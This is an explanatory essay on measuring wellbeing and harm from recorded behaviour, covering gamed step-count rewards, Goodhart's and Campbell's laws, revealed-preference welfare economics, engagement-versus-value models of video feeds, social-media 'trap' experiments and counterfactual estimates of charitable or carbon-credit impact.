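# Measuring wellbeing and harm from observed behaviour, and how such measures are gamed

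## What behavioural measures of wellbeing and harm are, and how they are used

A behavioural measure of wellbeing or harm is a figure computed from records of what people have done, used to judge how well those people are doing or how their conduct affects others. The records may be of purchases, clicks, steps, posts, payments, logged good deeds or arrests. Insurers, governments, employers, hospitals and technology companies rely on such figures because they can log an action far more easily than they can observe a person's health, happiness or decency. Social scientists have long called such a stand-in an indicator, which *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines as a set of statistics that can serve as a proxy for things nobody can measure directly.

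The action that a behavioural measure records may never have been closely related to the wellbeing or harm it is meant to measure. Or the two may have been closely related until somebody rewarded the action and people began doing it for the reward. A health insurer that pays its customers to walk has to worry about both problems.

### Steps and health

UnitedHealthcare's *Members may earn hundreds per year* describes a rewards programme that the American insurer offers through employers. Members earn $5.25 a week for walking 5,000 steps a day, which a phone or watch can count. The whole programme is worth $300 a year, or up to $1,000 if the employer pays for the larger version.

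Health is the *target* here, what we want to know about. The step count is the *behavioural proxy*, a recorded action or a score built from such records that stands in for the target. We test the proxy by comparing it with a *criterion*, a more trusted measure of the same target, such as a clinical diagnosis or a death certificate. *Validity* is the degree to which the proxy measures its target in a given population and for a given use.

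Step counts do fairly well on this test. *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults* (Ding and colleagues, 2025) pooled prospective studies, which record people's steps and then follow their health. Adults who took 7,000 steps a day had a 47 per cent lower risk of death and a 22 per cent lower risk of depressive symptoms than those who took 2,000, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates.

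Some of that gap probably exists because people who are already ill walk less. *Association of daily step counts and step intensity with mortality* draws on a US national health survey from 2005–2006. Among participants with a fatty-liver disease, those who took 4,000 to 7,999 steps a day died at 0.39 times the rate of those who took fewer, after adjustment for age and sex. The ratio rose to 0.47 once the researchers also adjusted for race, income and other differences, which suggests that those differences explained part of the gap. An insurer that only wants to identify healthy customers can use step counts whether illness reduces walking or walking prevents illness, but an insurer that pays customers to walk does good only if walking improves their health.

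The population studied also matters. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, published an expert's reaction to the Ding study. The expert pointed out that the underlying studies covered generally healthy people, so the findings do not carry over easily to people with chronic conditions. For older adults, *Limitations of Daily Step Count for Assessing Health in Older Adults* argues that one has to consider how hard people walk as well as how much.

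When a scheme pays members for their step count, a member can raise the count by walking more. This is *improvement*, because the proxy moves as a result of a change in the target. Sitting on the sofa and shaking the phone is *gaming*, because it moves the proxy without changing the target. Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015), in *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, offered 14 people $2 for each success at making a phone register walking while they sat, or sitting while they walked. Ten managed it to some degree, and most of the participants beat the first version of the software in more than 95 per cent of its once-a-second checks. Outside the laboratory, Fortune (2016) reported that contestants in office fitness competitions had attached their trackers to hamster wheels, power tools, ceiling fans and dogs, which can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day.

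Gaming need not involve cheating. Singapore's national scheme awards 10 points for reaching 5,000 steps in a day, 25 for 7,500 and 40 for 10,000, according to the Health Promotion Board's *National Steps Challenge Terms and Conditions*. Yet beyond 7,000 steps the extra benefit was modest for most of the health outcomes in the Ding study, as one of its researchers explains in the University of Sydney's *Rethink the 10,000 a day step goal, study suggests* (2025). A participant who honestly walks 10,000 steps instead of 7,500 therefore earns another 15 points for little extra health benefit. This counts as gaming whatever the participant intends, because the definition depends on the missing change in the target.

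Schemes like these raise step counts. *Commercial app use linked with sustained physical activity in two Canadian provinces* cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials in which incentives added 607 steps a day. *Evaluation of a Population-Wide Mobile Health Physical Activity Program in 696907 Adults* reports a rise of about 1,500 steps a day during the main period of an earlier season of the Singapore scheme. Most of the increase is probably walking, since 75 cents is a small reward for shaking a phone through 5,000 steps. But a ceiling fan can generate steps without any effort from the user, and in both cases the evidence of success is a higher step count, which is also what earned the reward. Only a different measure of fitness or health could show how much of the rise was improvement.

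### Three accounts of wellbeing

Health is comparatively easy to measure because doctors broadly agree on what it is, but it is only one part of wellbeing. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines wellbeing as what is intrinsically good for someone, unlike wealth, which is good only as a means. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this scheme standard but argues against it. Anyone who builds a measure of wellbeing favours one of these families, knowingly or not, because each makes different behaviour relevant.

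Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasant experience outweighs painful experience. No device records feelings directly, so behaviour can only be indirect evidence of them. Researchers who take this view look for behaviour that tends to accompany moods, such as broken sleep, cancelled plans or the wording of messages. Taking more steps matters only to the extent that the people walking feel better.

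Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces the current dominance of these theories to welfare economics: pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists began to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices. This inference is called revealed preference, and a good deal of modern data analysis depends on it.

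Objective list theories name things that are good for a person apart from pleasure or desire, such as knowledge and friendship. On these theories, behaviour can be very close to wellbeing itself. Time spent with friends is nearly the same as the good of friendship, and a step count is relevant if health is on the list, whether or not the person enjoys walking. But someone has to decide what goes on the list, and critics call the approach elitist because it can rate people as well off for having things they neither want nor enjoy. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy desires. A measure based on the hybrid theory needs data on feelings or wants as well as activities.

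One of Parfit's cases shows how widely accounts of wellbeing can disagree about the same behaviour. A drug is free and always available. It gives no pleasure, but each morning the addict wants it badly and will suffer without it. If a device logged every dose, a score that added up satisfied desires would rise every day. A hedonist would count only the suffering averted, and a list theorist who included autonomy would probably count the habit as a loss. Desire theorists can reply by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, including the desire not to be an addict. That may well be right, but a daily log of doses would contain little evidence of such a desire.

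Robert Nozick's experience machine is an awkward case for hedonism. It gives its user the experience of, say, writing a great novel while they are plugged in. A perfect measure of mood would put that person near the top of the scale, even though a record of their actions would be almost empty.

### The actor's wellbeing and the effect on others

All three accounts concern what is good *for* the person. The effects of the person's conduct on other people are a separate thing to measure, but measures often conflate the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a gift to a development charity. The gift may be morally good and may benefit the recipients, but whether giving is good for the giver remains an open question. Aristotle thought that virtue was part of the virtuous person's own good. Even if he was right, that claim needs an argument and cannot be established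 from a record of payments.

A person's wellbeing is different from the harm they do to others. A man who straps his fitness tracker to a dog to win an office competition may be in excellent health, but he is still cheating his colleagues. An arrest record is at best evidence of harm to others, and hardly evidence at all of how the arrested person's own life is going. A score that adds hours of volunteering to hours of sleep measures neither well. The organisation running the scheme may also have other aims. UnitedHealthcare presents its rewards as a way both to improve health and to lower costs, and a change that serves one of those aims may not serve the other.

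### Why use behaviour at all

Wellbeing can also be measured by asking people how their lives are going and how they feel. Their answers, called subjective wellbeing, are the usual criterion in this field. Fabian, Agarwala and colleagues (2021) describe the standard questions in *Wellbeing Public Policy Needs More Theory*. Respondents report which moods and emotions they felt in the last 24 hours and rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. Such answers have known faults. People misremember, and they like to look good in front of an interviewer. They may also use the scale differently over time, so a 7 this year can stand for a different level of satisfaction than a 7 five years ago. Researchers call this scale norming.

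A sensor avoids much of this. It records each step as it happens, so nobody has to remember it, and it runs every day at almost no cost on a phone the owner already has. *Association between behavioral phenotypes and sustained use of smartphones and wearable devices* argues for trackers as a convenient replacement for self-reports that are burdensome and sometimes less reliable. A serious weakness, which the paper also describes, is that people tend to stop using the devices. The record is continuous only for those who keep using them, and they may well differ from those who stop.

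The most easily lost of these advantages is that people's wish to look good doesn't distort the measure. It lasts only as long as the walker has no reason to try to influence what the phone records.

### Three uses, in order of pressure

Describing a population is the lowest-stakes use of a behavioural measure. When researchers analyse step counts from a national health survey, no participant gains or loses anything from the result, and random errors in individual counts largely average out.

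Behavioural measures have more serious consequences when they are used to make decisions about individuals. Researchers have used patients' step counts to predict who will return to hospital. The American Medical Association warns that insurers could use data from wearables to raise a customer's premiums or refuse cover, and that no regulation prevents it. Errors no longer average out as they would across a group, so a person whose device undercounts is put at a disadvantage. People also have a motive to interfere with the measurement, even when nobody has offered them a reward. Saeb and colleagues give the example of hospital patients whose tracker is meant to ensure they do not leave bed without help, and who might find a way of walking that it cannot detect.

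A measure is most exposed to gaming when it is used to reward conduct. The scheme has to announce what it pays for, and it pays every week, so participants learn exactly which number to change and have time to practise. Evidence that a measure is valid for one use does not show that it is valid for another. The Ding study linked step counts to death rates among people who were presumably mostly not paid by the step, so it does not establish what a step count means among people who are.

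### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two men described this problem in the 1970s. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), they noticed it independently, with Campbell first.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, proposed what he called pessimistic laws in a paper on planned social change. The paper circulated in the mid-1970s and appeared in a journal in 1979. Campbell wrote that the more a quantitative indicator is used for a society's decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

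His police example includes both problems. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could make the rate misleading by leaving a complaint unrecorded until they had solved it. Bargaining with suspects also distorted justice. A burglar caught in the act got a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who studied the practice, believed that many of the confessions were false. In colonial Hanoi, the French government paid for rat tails as proof of dead rats (University of Bonn, 2023). Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some residents set up rat farms.

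Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His best comparison came from Chicago, where people trusted the census but not the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had almost none. He thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for much.

The British economist Charles Goodhart came to the problem through monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by monetary aggregates, which measure the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income, and by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 could account for some of the breakdown, but it seemed worst in the aggregates that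 the authorities had chosen as targets, as Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018). At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he therefore remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He meant it as a humorous aside and claimed no deep analysis behind it. He has since added that authorities with a target to meet may ignore manipulation they notice so that they can claim success.

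Of the two claims, Goodhart's is narrower in that it concerns a relationship between quantities and leaves out any damage to the process behind them, but broader in that it does not require anyone to be corrupt. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates it with wedding rings. Ring sales might genuinely predict births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would still fail, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

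The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Keith Hoskin, who wrote on the history of accountability, had sharpened Goodhart's remark into a rule about every measure that becomes a target a year earlier. A "target" in Strathern's sentence is an official goal for a number, whereas the target of a measurement is the thing one wants to know. Her wording also drops Goodhart's "tend to", so it doesn't allow for a rewarded measure that gets worse but remains useful, as step counts may well do. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) suggest that writers have stretched the term "Goodhart's law" until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and they separate several mechanisms that it covers.

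*When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the higher-education think tank HEPI, describes academics and managers at British universities who fit research topics to what they think journals expect, tune their teaching indicators and respond strategically to student satisfaction systems. Student satisfaction is measured by surveys, so asking people instead of observing their behaviour doesn't prevent gaming once the answers are rewarded. Campbell predicted that if governments judged local services by opinion polls, there would be campaigns to get respondents to give the desired answers, and something like ballot-box stuffing.

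## Deciding what people's choices show about their own wellbeing

A choice can be poor evidence of how well someone is doing, even when nobody has offered a reward for making it. If a shopper takes tea when coffee costs the same, an economist relying on revealed preference would infer that the shopper prefers tea. A video platform that recommends more of whatever its users watch draws a similar inference from clicks.

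Someone can prefer tea without being better off with it. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, discusses three premises from the economist Douglas Bernheim that connect preference to wellbeing. The premises, any of which could be false, are that people are the best judges of their own wellbeing, that their judgements follow coherent and stable preferences, and that those preferences guide their choices.

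### What revealed preference takes for granted

Anyone working with a record of choices needs to check whether these premises hold. One is that the choices are consistent. A shopper's choices would be inconsistent if she always took strawberry jam when there was only one other flavour, but took nothing when there were thirty, even though the jam was the same. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) uses this case, loosely based on a real experiment, and concludes that the choices alone cannot show whether the shopper is better off with the jam or without it.

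The chooser also has to know what the options are. When American visitors to Britain get hurt because they looked left before stepping into the road and the traffic came from the right, their choice to step out doesn't show that they wanted an accident.

People's choices can also reflect a lack of self-control. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will move it. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

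Finally, the option must be worth taking regardless of what other people choose. Someone may join a messaging app only because all their friends have moved to it from their old one. They are better off joining than staying behind alone, but they may have been happier before the new app existed.

Even a record that meets all these conditions can mislead. Bernheim (2008), in a lecture also titled *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, imagines someone who always splits a cash prize equally with a partner because keeping it all would make them feel guilty. They might be happiest if somebody else made them keep it all, since they would then be blameless. No choice could reveal this, because choosing to have somebody else do so would bring the guilt back. An observer would therefore misjudge the person's wellbeing even though their choices are consistent.

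Bernheim defines welfare by people's choices rather than treating those choices as clues to a hidden state. He offers several reasons for respecting choice. Some libertarians regard self-determination as a right, whatever it does for happiness, but that doesn't help with measuring wellbeing. A more useful reason is the presumption that people are probably better off with A if they consistently choose it over B and nobody can get them to choose B without misleading, confusing or coercing them. Bernheim admits that this presumption rests largely on introspection.

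### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel defined "consistently" by saying that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if, in every choice situation that counts, they never choose y when x is available. A choice situation consists of a set of options, X, and the conditions of the choice, d, such as the time of day, the order of the list or the default. If C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation, then the person unambiguously chooses x over y when y is absent from C(X, d) in every situation that counts and where X contains both.

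Suppose a nurse uses a hospital canteen's app to order a snack for nine in the evening. The menu has crisps, salad and rice cakes. She picks the salad when she orders in the morning and the crisps when she orders at nine. She does not unambiguously choose either one over the other, because she picks each at a time when both are on the menu. The criterion therefore does not rank salad against crisps, but it ranks both above rice cakes, which she takes only if the canteen has run out of everything else.

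Her orders conflict only because both are for the same snack at the same hour. If the morning order were for breakfast, the two orders would show only that she likes salad for breakfast and crisps at night. Bernheim separates what she chooses from the conditions under which she chooses by asking what would change if somebody else decided for her. Her hunger when she eats would stay the same, so it belongs to the description of the snack. Her hunger when she orders concerns only the act of choosing, so it belongs to the conditions. If a canteen logs when she ordered but not when she ate, it cannot tell whether her orders conflict.

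Rankings of this kind cannot be circular. Suppose the nurse unambiguously chose salad over crisps, crisps over rice cakes and rice cakes over salad. Faced with all three, she could not pick any of them, because each would always lose to one of the others. Since she does pick something, the circle is impossible. When she picks an option in a situation that counts, the criterion also never ranks it below another option on the same menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property leaves more pairs unranked.

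The criterion can still leave many pairs unranked when someone's choices conflict often. A narrow record creates the opposite problem by hiding conflicts. If the canteen took orders only at night, its log would show crisps every time, and the nurse would seem to have chosen them unambiguously. But the definition covers what she would choose in all the situations that count, including those for which nobody has data. Bernheim and Rangel allow a model of her behaviour to fill such gaps, though the result is then only as reliable as the model.

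### Which choices to discard

To get an answer about the crisps, somebody has to discard some of the nurse's orders. She unambiguously chooses salad if her night orders don't count, and crisps if her morning orders don't. An argument for keeping the morning orders is that she places them at a distance from temptation, when lapses of self-control are less likely. But people may appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and overthink it at a distance, which would favour the night orders.

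Asking the nurse herself which orders should count would not settle the question, though it might seem fairer. She would have to answer before nine o'clock, so her answer would be another decision made in advance, and the value of such decisions is what is in dispute. Asking her whether that answer should count would raise the same problem again, with no natural stopping point.

Software that learns from a usage log tends to follow the majority of a person's choices. If the nurse orders at night four times a week and in the morning once, it will recommend the crisps she orders at night, although nobody decided that her night orders were the better guide. Bernheim and Rangel find two faults with a majority rule. There are many ways to count situations, since varying trivial details creates as many new ones as you like. A rare situation may also be the one in which she chooses best, for example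 if she usually misunderstands the menu and only once had someone explain it to her.

The economist Robert Sugden objects to sorting good choices from bad. An analyst who discards the nurse's night orders seems to assume that inside her is a rational person who wants salad, and that her psychology gets in the way. Sugden calls this "inner rational agent" psychologically ungrounded, and argues that most behavioural economists implicitly rely on it when they make recommendations. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) defends the same criticism of what it calls "preference purification". If they are right, the judgement in favour of salad comes from the analyst and not from the nurse's choices.

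Bernheim sets a high bar for discarding any choice. He thinks the most promising ground for doing so is evidence that the person got the facts wrong. Suppose someone chooses one option after hearing a description, and another after receiving part of the description in writing. If the room was dark, or an eye doctor has certified the person as blind, we should trust the choice they made after hearing the description. A simple test of what the person knew would often be enough. On this view, a mistake is a misunderstanding of the options, and an analyst can only call a choice a mistake if the same person chooses differently when they understand. The visitors to Britain are mistaken in this sense, because they choose differently when they notice the traffic.

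By this standard, the nurse's night orders probably still count as evidence about her wellbeing, because she knows what crisps are and a craving is not a factual error. They would not count if she wrongly believed the crisps were low in salt and switched to salad on learning the truth. Addiction is a harder case. Bernheim and Rangel argue from neuroscience that repeated drug use damages the brain's system for forecasting rewards, so that it malfunctions when the user encounters cues associated with the drug. They would discard choices made around those cues. Whether crisps or phones have a similar effect is an empirical question.

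Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, considers Sugden's critique powerful against most earlier approaches, but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands it if we rethink what welfare measurement is for. Their framework avoids claims about hidden true preferences, but it still requires some outside judgement. Someone has to decide that a factual error disqualifies a choice and a craving doesn't, and that can't be settled from the nurse's orders. Bernheim's standard makes this judgement narrow enough for others to check. Anyone who discards choices can publish the rule and the evidence for it, and show how the result changes if the discarded choices are put back in.

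### How usage can rise while value falls

Kleinberg and colleagues study a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how much they use it. They model each user as having an impulsive part, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a considered part, which looks ahead. They assume that only the considered part's preferences count as what the user really wants, whereas Bernheim and Rangel would leave a conflict between the two parts unresolved.

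The user watches a stream of items, such as short videos. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered part, for as long as it remains interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time an item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered part still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive part, so that the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

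The considered part stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive part. On average that takes another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and gives nothing in return. Adding the two phases together gives

Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

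The considered part also decides whether to open the app at all, and does not open it if the expected net value is negative.

Longer interest (a higher q) makes sessions longer and, as long as v is greater than W, more valuable. More moreishness (a higher p) makes sessions longer and less valuable. To see how large the difference can be, set W at 1 and v at 1.5:

| Content | Items the user wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
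|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Very moreish (q = 0.9, p = 5/6) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 14/15, p = 0) | 15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two sessions are equally long, but one is worth nothing to the user and the other is worth more than any other session in the table. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it kept making its content more moreish, usage would climb until p passed 5/6, and then the user would quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this may be why people who announce that they are deleting their account are often among a platform's heaviest users.

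Some moreishness can be worth having, because gripping content is often better. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, while q stays at 0.9. Net value then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, where a session lasts 11 items. Usage and net value rise together until that point, after which usage keeps growing but value falls, reaching zero at p ≈ 0.9, where a session lasts almost 19 items. A platform that tested small changes at the lower end of this range would find that usage was an excellent guide to value, and could then keep increasing usage after value had started to fall.

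Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most-used content can differ from the most valuable content for only two reasons. The most-used content may be more moreish. Or, even without any lapse of self-control, it may hold users' interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

By the same reasoning, a platform that maximises usage comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. Suppose that at most one item in ten hooks the user, that average values stay within 0.05 of 1.5, and that the best possible session is 10 items long. Under the bound that Kleinberg and colleagues derive, maximising usage then loses at most about 1.2 out of a best possible value of around 5. A reference library might meet these conditions. A feed of short videos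 probably wouldn't, though the platform could roughly estimate p by asking users how long they had wanted to stay and comparing that with how long they did.

The platform in the model fails its users even though it wants only to benefit them, because it treats usage as a sign of preference. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how much they will get out of a visit, so nobody in it keeps returning to an app that leaves them worse off than staying away. Real users may predict less accurately. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026) reports an estimate by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that digital addiction drives about a third of social media use. Addiction in their sense differs from moreishness, but a share that large would make total hours a poor measure of what users gain.

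### When everyone else is using it

The user in that model decides alone and loses only the content by staying away. On a social network, a user who stays away may also miss what their friends are talking about. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people might use a platform willingly and still prefer that it didn't exist.

A person can be in a trap when using a platform makes them better off than quitting alone, but worse off than if nobody used it. Two quantities identify this case. The first is how much better off the person is using the platform than not using it while everyone else continues to use it. The second is how much better off they are using it than they would be if nobody did. If the first is positive and the second is negative, the person is in a trap because they are right to stay, given what others do, but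 would be better off if nobody used the platform. This can happen only if being a non-user among users is worse for them than nobody using the platform.

The experiments took place in the summer of 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' 2024 manuscript of the article describes three steps for people who already used TikTok or Instagram. In the first, students answered yes or no to a series of offers, which narrowed down the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks while others kept theirs. A computer would then draw an offer at random, and a selected student would get that amount if it was above their minimum, so students who asked for more than they wanted could only miss out on an offer worth taking.

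In the second step, the students named a price again, this time assuming that the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate too. In the third, they chose whether all participants, including themselves, should deactivate. They could ask to be paid for this outcome or offer to pay for it. The researchers promised to compensate the other students exactly for their loss, so that a student who wanted everyone off the platform need not worry about harming them.

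| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users worse off because the platform exists | 60% | 46% |
| Share of non-users who would pay for others to quit | 83% | 56% |

The average user would have paid for everyone to quit, but about 90 per cent wanted money to quit alone, which an analyst relying on revealed preference would take as proof that they benefit. The difference between the two TikTok averages implies that a typical user would be about $79 worse off as the only one without TikTok than on a campus where nobody had it. If they stay, they are only $24 worse off than on that campus. The calculation is rough, because the students could state negative values only in the third step, but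 it explains why people would use something they wish would go away.

Instagram is a closer case. Its average is negative, but fewer than half of its users are worse off, and the median user would have needed about $10 to accept a joint shutdown.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports why users stay on a platform that they wish they and their friends could leave. The most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 40 per cent of these TikTok users and 76 per cent of these Instagram users. The experiment also found that people who don't use TikTok would have paid $65 on average to get others off it. A platform that measured wellbeing by its users' behaviour would therefore miss some of the people it affects most.

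A general dislike of technology companies could have produced similar answers. To check, the researchers ran the same experiment on map and navigation apps, where it matters much less whether friends use them too. Users still placed a positive value on keeping the apps rather than having everyone give them up, and only 5 per cent of respondents said they would prefer a world without them. The different price ranges don't explain the result either. Even if every student who would have quit alone for nothing had been willing to pay the maximum to do so, the average payment needed to quit alone would still be $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

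The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and the rest may value the platforms more. Among Instagram users who declined, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, against 57 per cent of those who agreed. A joint shutdown also required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up, so the students were valuing a shutdown that never took place. They had put the likelihood of an Instagram shutdown at about 45 per cent, and those who thought it likelier were no less willing to pay for it.

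The answers also vary with the question. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, although 60 per cent would have paid for a four-week shutdown on campus. Perhaps some wanted only a break. Either figure is high for a product that its users choose freely every day, but a policy based on the 60 per cent figure could be badly wrong.

Traps may also exist for other products. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44 per cent of people who owned a luxury brand's products said they would prefer a world without the brand, and 91 per cent of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. The questions were hypothetical, with no money at stake, so the answers are weaker evidence than the experiments.

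Bursztyn and colleagues still infer wellbeing from choices, and the students they studied could have misjudged what a month without TikTok would be like. But they gave those students different options from the ones a usage log captures. A log records choices between using a platform and being left out of it, so it cannot show how either compares with a world in which the platform doesn't exist.

### A test for any record of choices

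The questions below help decide whether a record of people choosing x shows that x was good for them. If every answer is yes, the record is reasonable evidence that these people got what they wanted. Anyone who thinks wellbeing consists in feeling good will still need evidence of how they felt. Any answer that is no or unknown limits what can be concluded.

1. **Do we know what they turned down?** A choice can show only that x was better than the other options on the menu. If the canteen had only crisps left, an order for crisps shows little.
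2. **Did they understand the options?** Look for evidence, such as a short quiz or what the same people chose after a clearer explanation. Disapproving of the choice is not evidence of a misunderstanding.
3. **Would they choose x at another time, or from a differently arranged menu?** If not, report the conflict. Anyone who discards one side of it should state the rule and show the result both ways.
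4. **Did they decide on each unit that the record counts?** Ordering a film is a decision. The ninth video in a feed that plays automatically may not be, so the number of videos watched can overstate what the viewer wanted.
5. **Would they still want x if other people stopped choosing it?** If not, ask what they would give for everyone to stop, and put the same question to people who never chose x at all.

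## Deciding whether a record of actions shows benefit or harm to others

People's choices are at least some evidence of what they want for themselves, but much weaker evidence of how those choices affect others, who had no part in making them. A charity can keep a flawless record of the fuel-efficient stoves it gave to villagers without knowing whether the villagers now burn less wood.

Researchers tested an Indian stove project that had approval to sell carbon credits, each of which stands for a tonne of carbon dioxide (or its equivalent in other gases) kept out of the air. They gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households, picked at random, and found no significant difference in wood use between the two groups. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) reports that 40 per cent of the households with a new stove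 kept using the old one. The researchers also suspected that some families cooked larger meals on the new stove.

### Whether it happened, who did it and whether it helped

To credit the charity, we have to establish that the stoves arrived, that this charity supplied them, and that people are better off than they would have been without them. Better record-keeping helps a great deal with the first two. A photograph with a time and location shows the stove in the kitchen, and a signature ties the delivery to the charity. A tamper-proof ledger stops anyone from quietly changing an entry later, but not from making a false one.

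To tell whether the stove saved any wood, we also need to know how much the family would have used without it, even if a sensor recorded every hour that the stove burned. In the Indian trial, that information came from the 91 households that had no new stove, and so had no delivery to log.

A record can be complete and accurate even when the recorded act does harm. The American retailer Sears paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992. The repairs were real, the shop knew who had done them, and the customers had agreed to them.

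### What a court can check and what colleagues can see

Economists who study contracts distinguish what the people involved can observe from what they can verify, meaning prove to a third party such as a court. The manager of a care home may see that one carer is unusually good at calming frightened residents, but would struggle to prove it to a judge. The manager could easily prove how many residents the carer washed and dressed, but that number leaves out much of what makes the carer valuable.

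*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) examines how an employer should respond to this. In its model, a worker's effort, *a*, is the probability of producing something worth 1 to the firm. The worker and the firm both see whether this happened, but neither can prove it to a court, which can see only a proxy that comes out well with probability *μa*. The multiplier *μ* averages 1 but changes from day to day, and only the worker knows its value in advance. When *μ* is close to zero, hard work helps the firm but barely affects the proxy, and when *μ* is well above 1, a little effort improves the proxy far more than it helps the firm.

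If the firm can pay only for the proxy, the best bonus is

Bonus = 1/(1 + variance of *μ*)

With a perfect proxy, *μ* is always 1 and the bonus equals the full value of the contribution. If *μ* is 0.5 on half of the days and 1.5 on the others, the bonus should fall to 0.8 of that value. If the two values are 0.1 and 1.9, it should fall to about 0.55. *μ* averages 1 in all three cases, but the bonus should be smaller the more erratically the proxy follows the contribution.

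The firm can also promise a bonus for contributions it sees but can't prove. No court will enforce such a promise, so the firm will keep it only while it values its reputation with workers more than the money it would save by breaking its word. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, paid its workers by the piece and added a bonus based on managers' judgments of their cooperation, innovation and dependability. In a typical year the bonus made up half of a worker's pay.

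Better verifiable measures can undermine this kind of appraisal. If the proxy is good enough, a firm that breaks its promise can pay by the proxy from then on and lose little, so workers have no reason to trust the promise. In the 1994 published version of their article, Baker and colleagues show that this can happen even where the promise would otherwise have produced the best possible result. In other circumstances, a better proxy makes the relationship more valuable, so the firm is more likely to keep its word. A care home that installs detailed task logging should therefore check that managers still notice and reward work that the log doesn't record.

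Managers have favourites, which biases their appraisals. Appraisal also depends on someone having been able to see the benefit. A good manager may have a fair idea of how the residents would have fared with a different carer, but nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened to a forest.

### Working out what would have happened anyway

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the person or project had not acted. Suppose a forest protection project forecasts that loggers and farmers would clear 150 hectares without it. They clear 50, so the project claims to have saved 100. But comparable forests with no project lost 70 hectares over the same period. The best estimate is that the project saved 20 hectares, a fifth of what it claimed.

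Satellites can confirm that 50 hectares were lost, and everyone may agree on that figure. The dispute is about the estimate that 150 hectares would have been lost without the project. If the comparable forests had lost only 40 hectares, the same satellite record would mean that the project had probably made matters worse.

The benefit of an individual good deed also depends on what would have happened without it. A volunteer who takes a four-hour shift at a food bank with a long waiting list of helpers adds only the difference between their work and that of the person who would have replaced them. If the food bank would otherwise have closed for the evening, the same shift could do a great deal of good. A log of volunteering hours doesn't capture this difference, because it records four hours in both cases.

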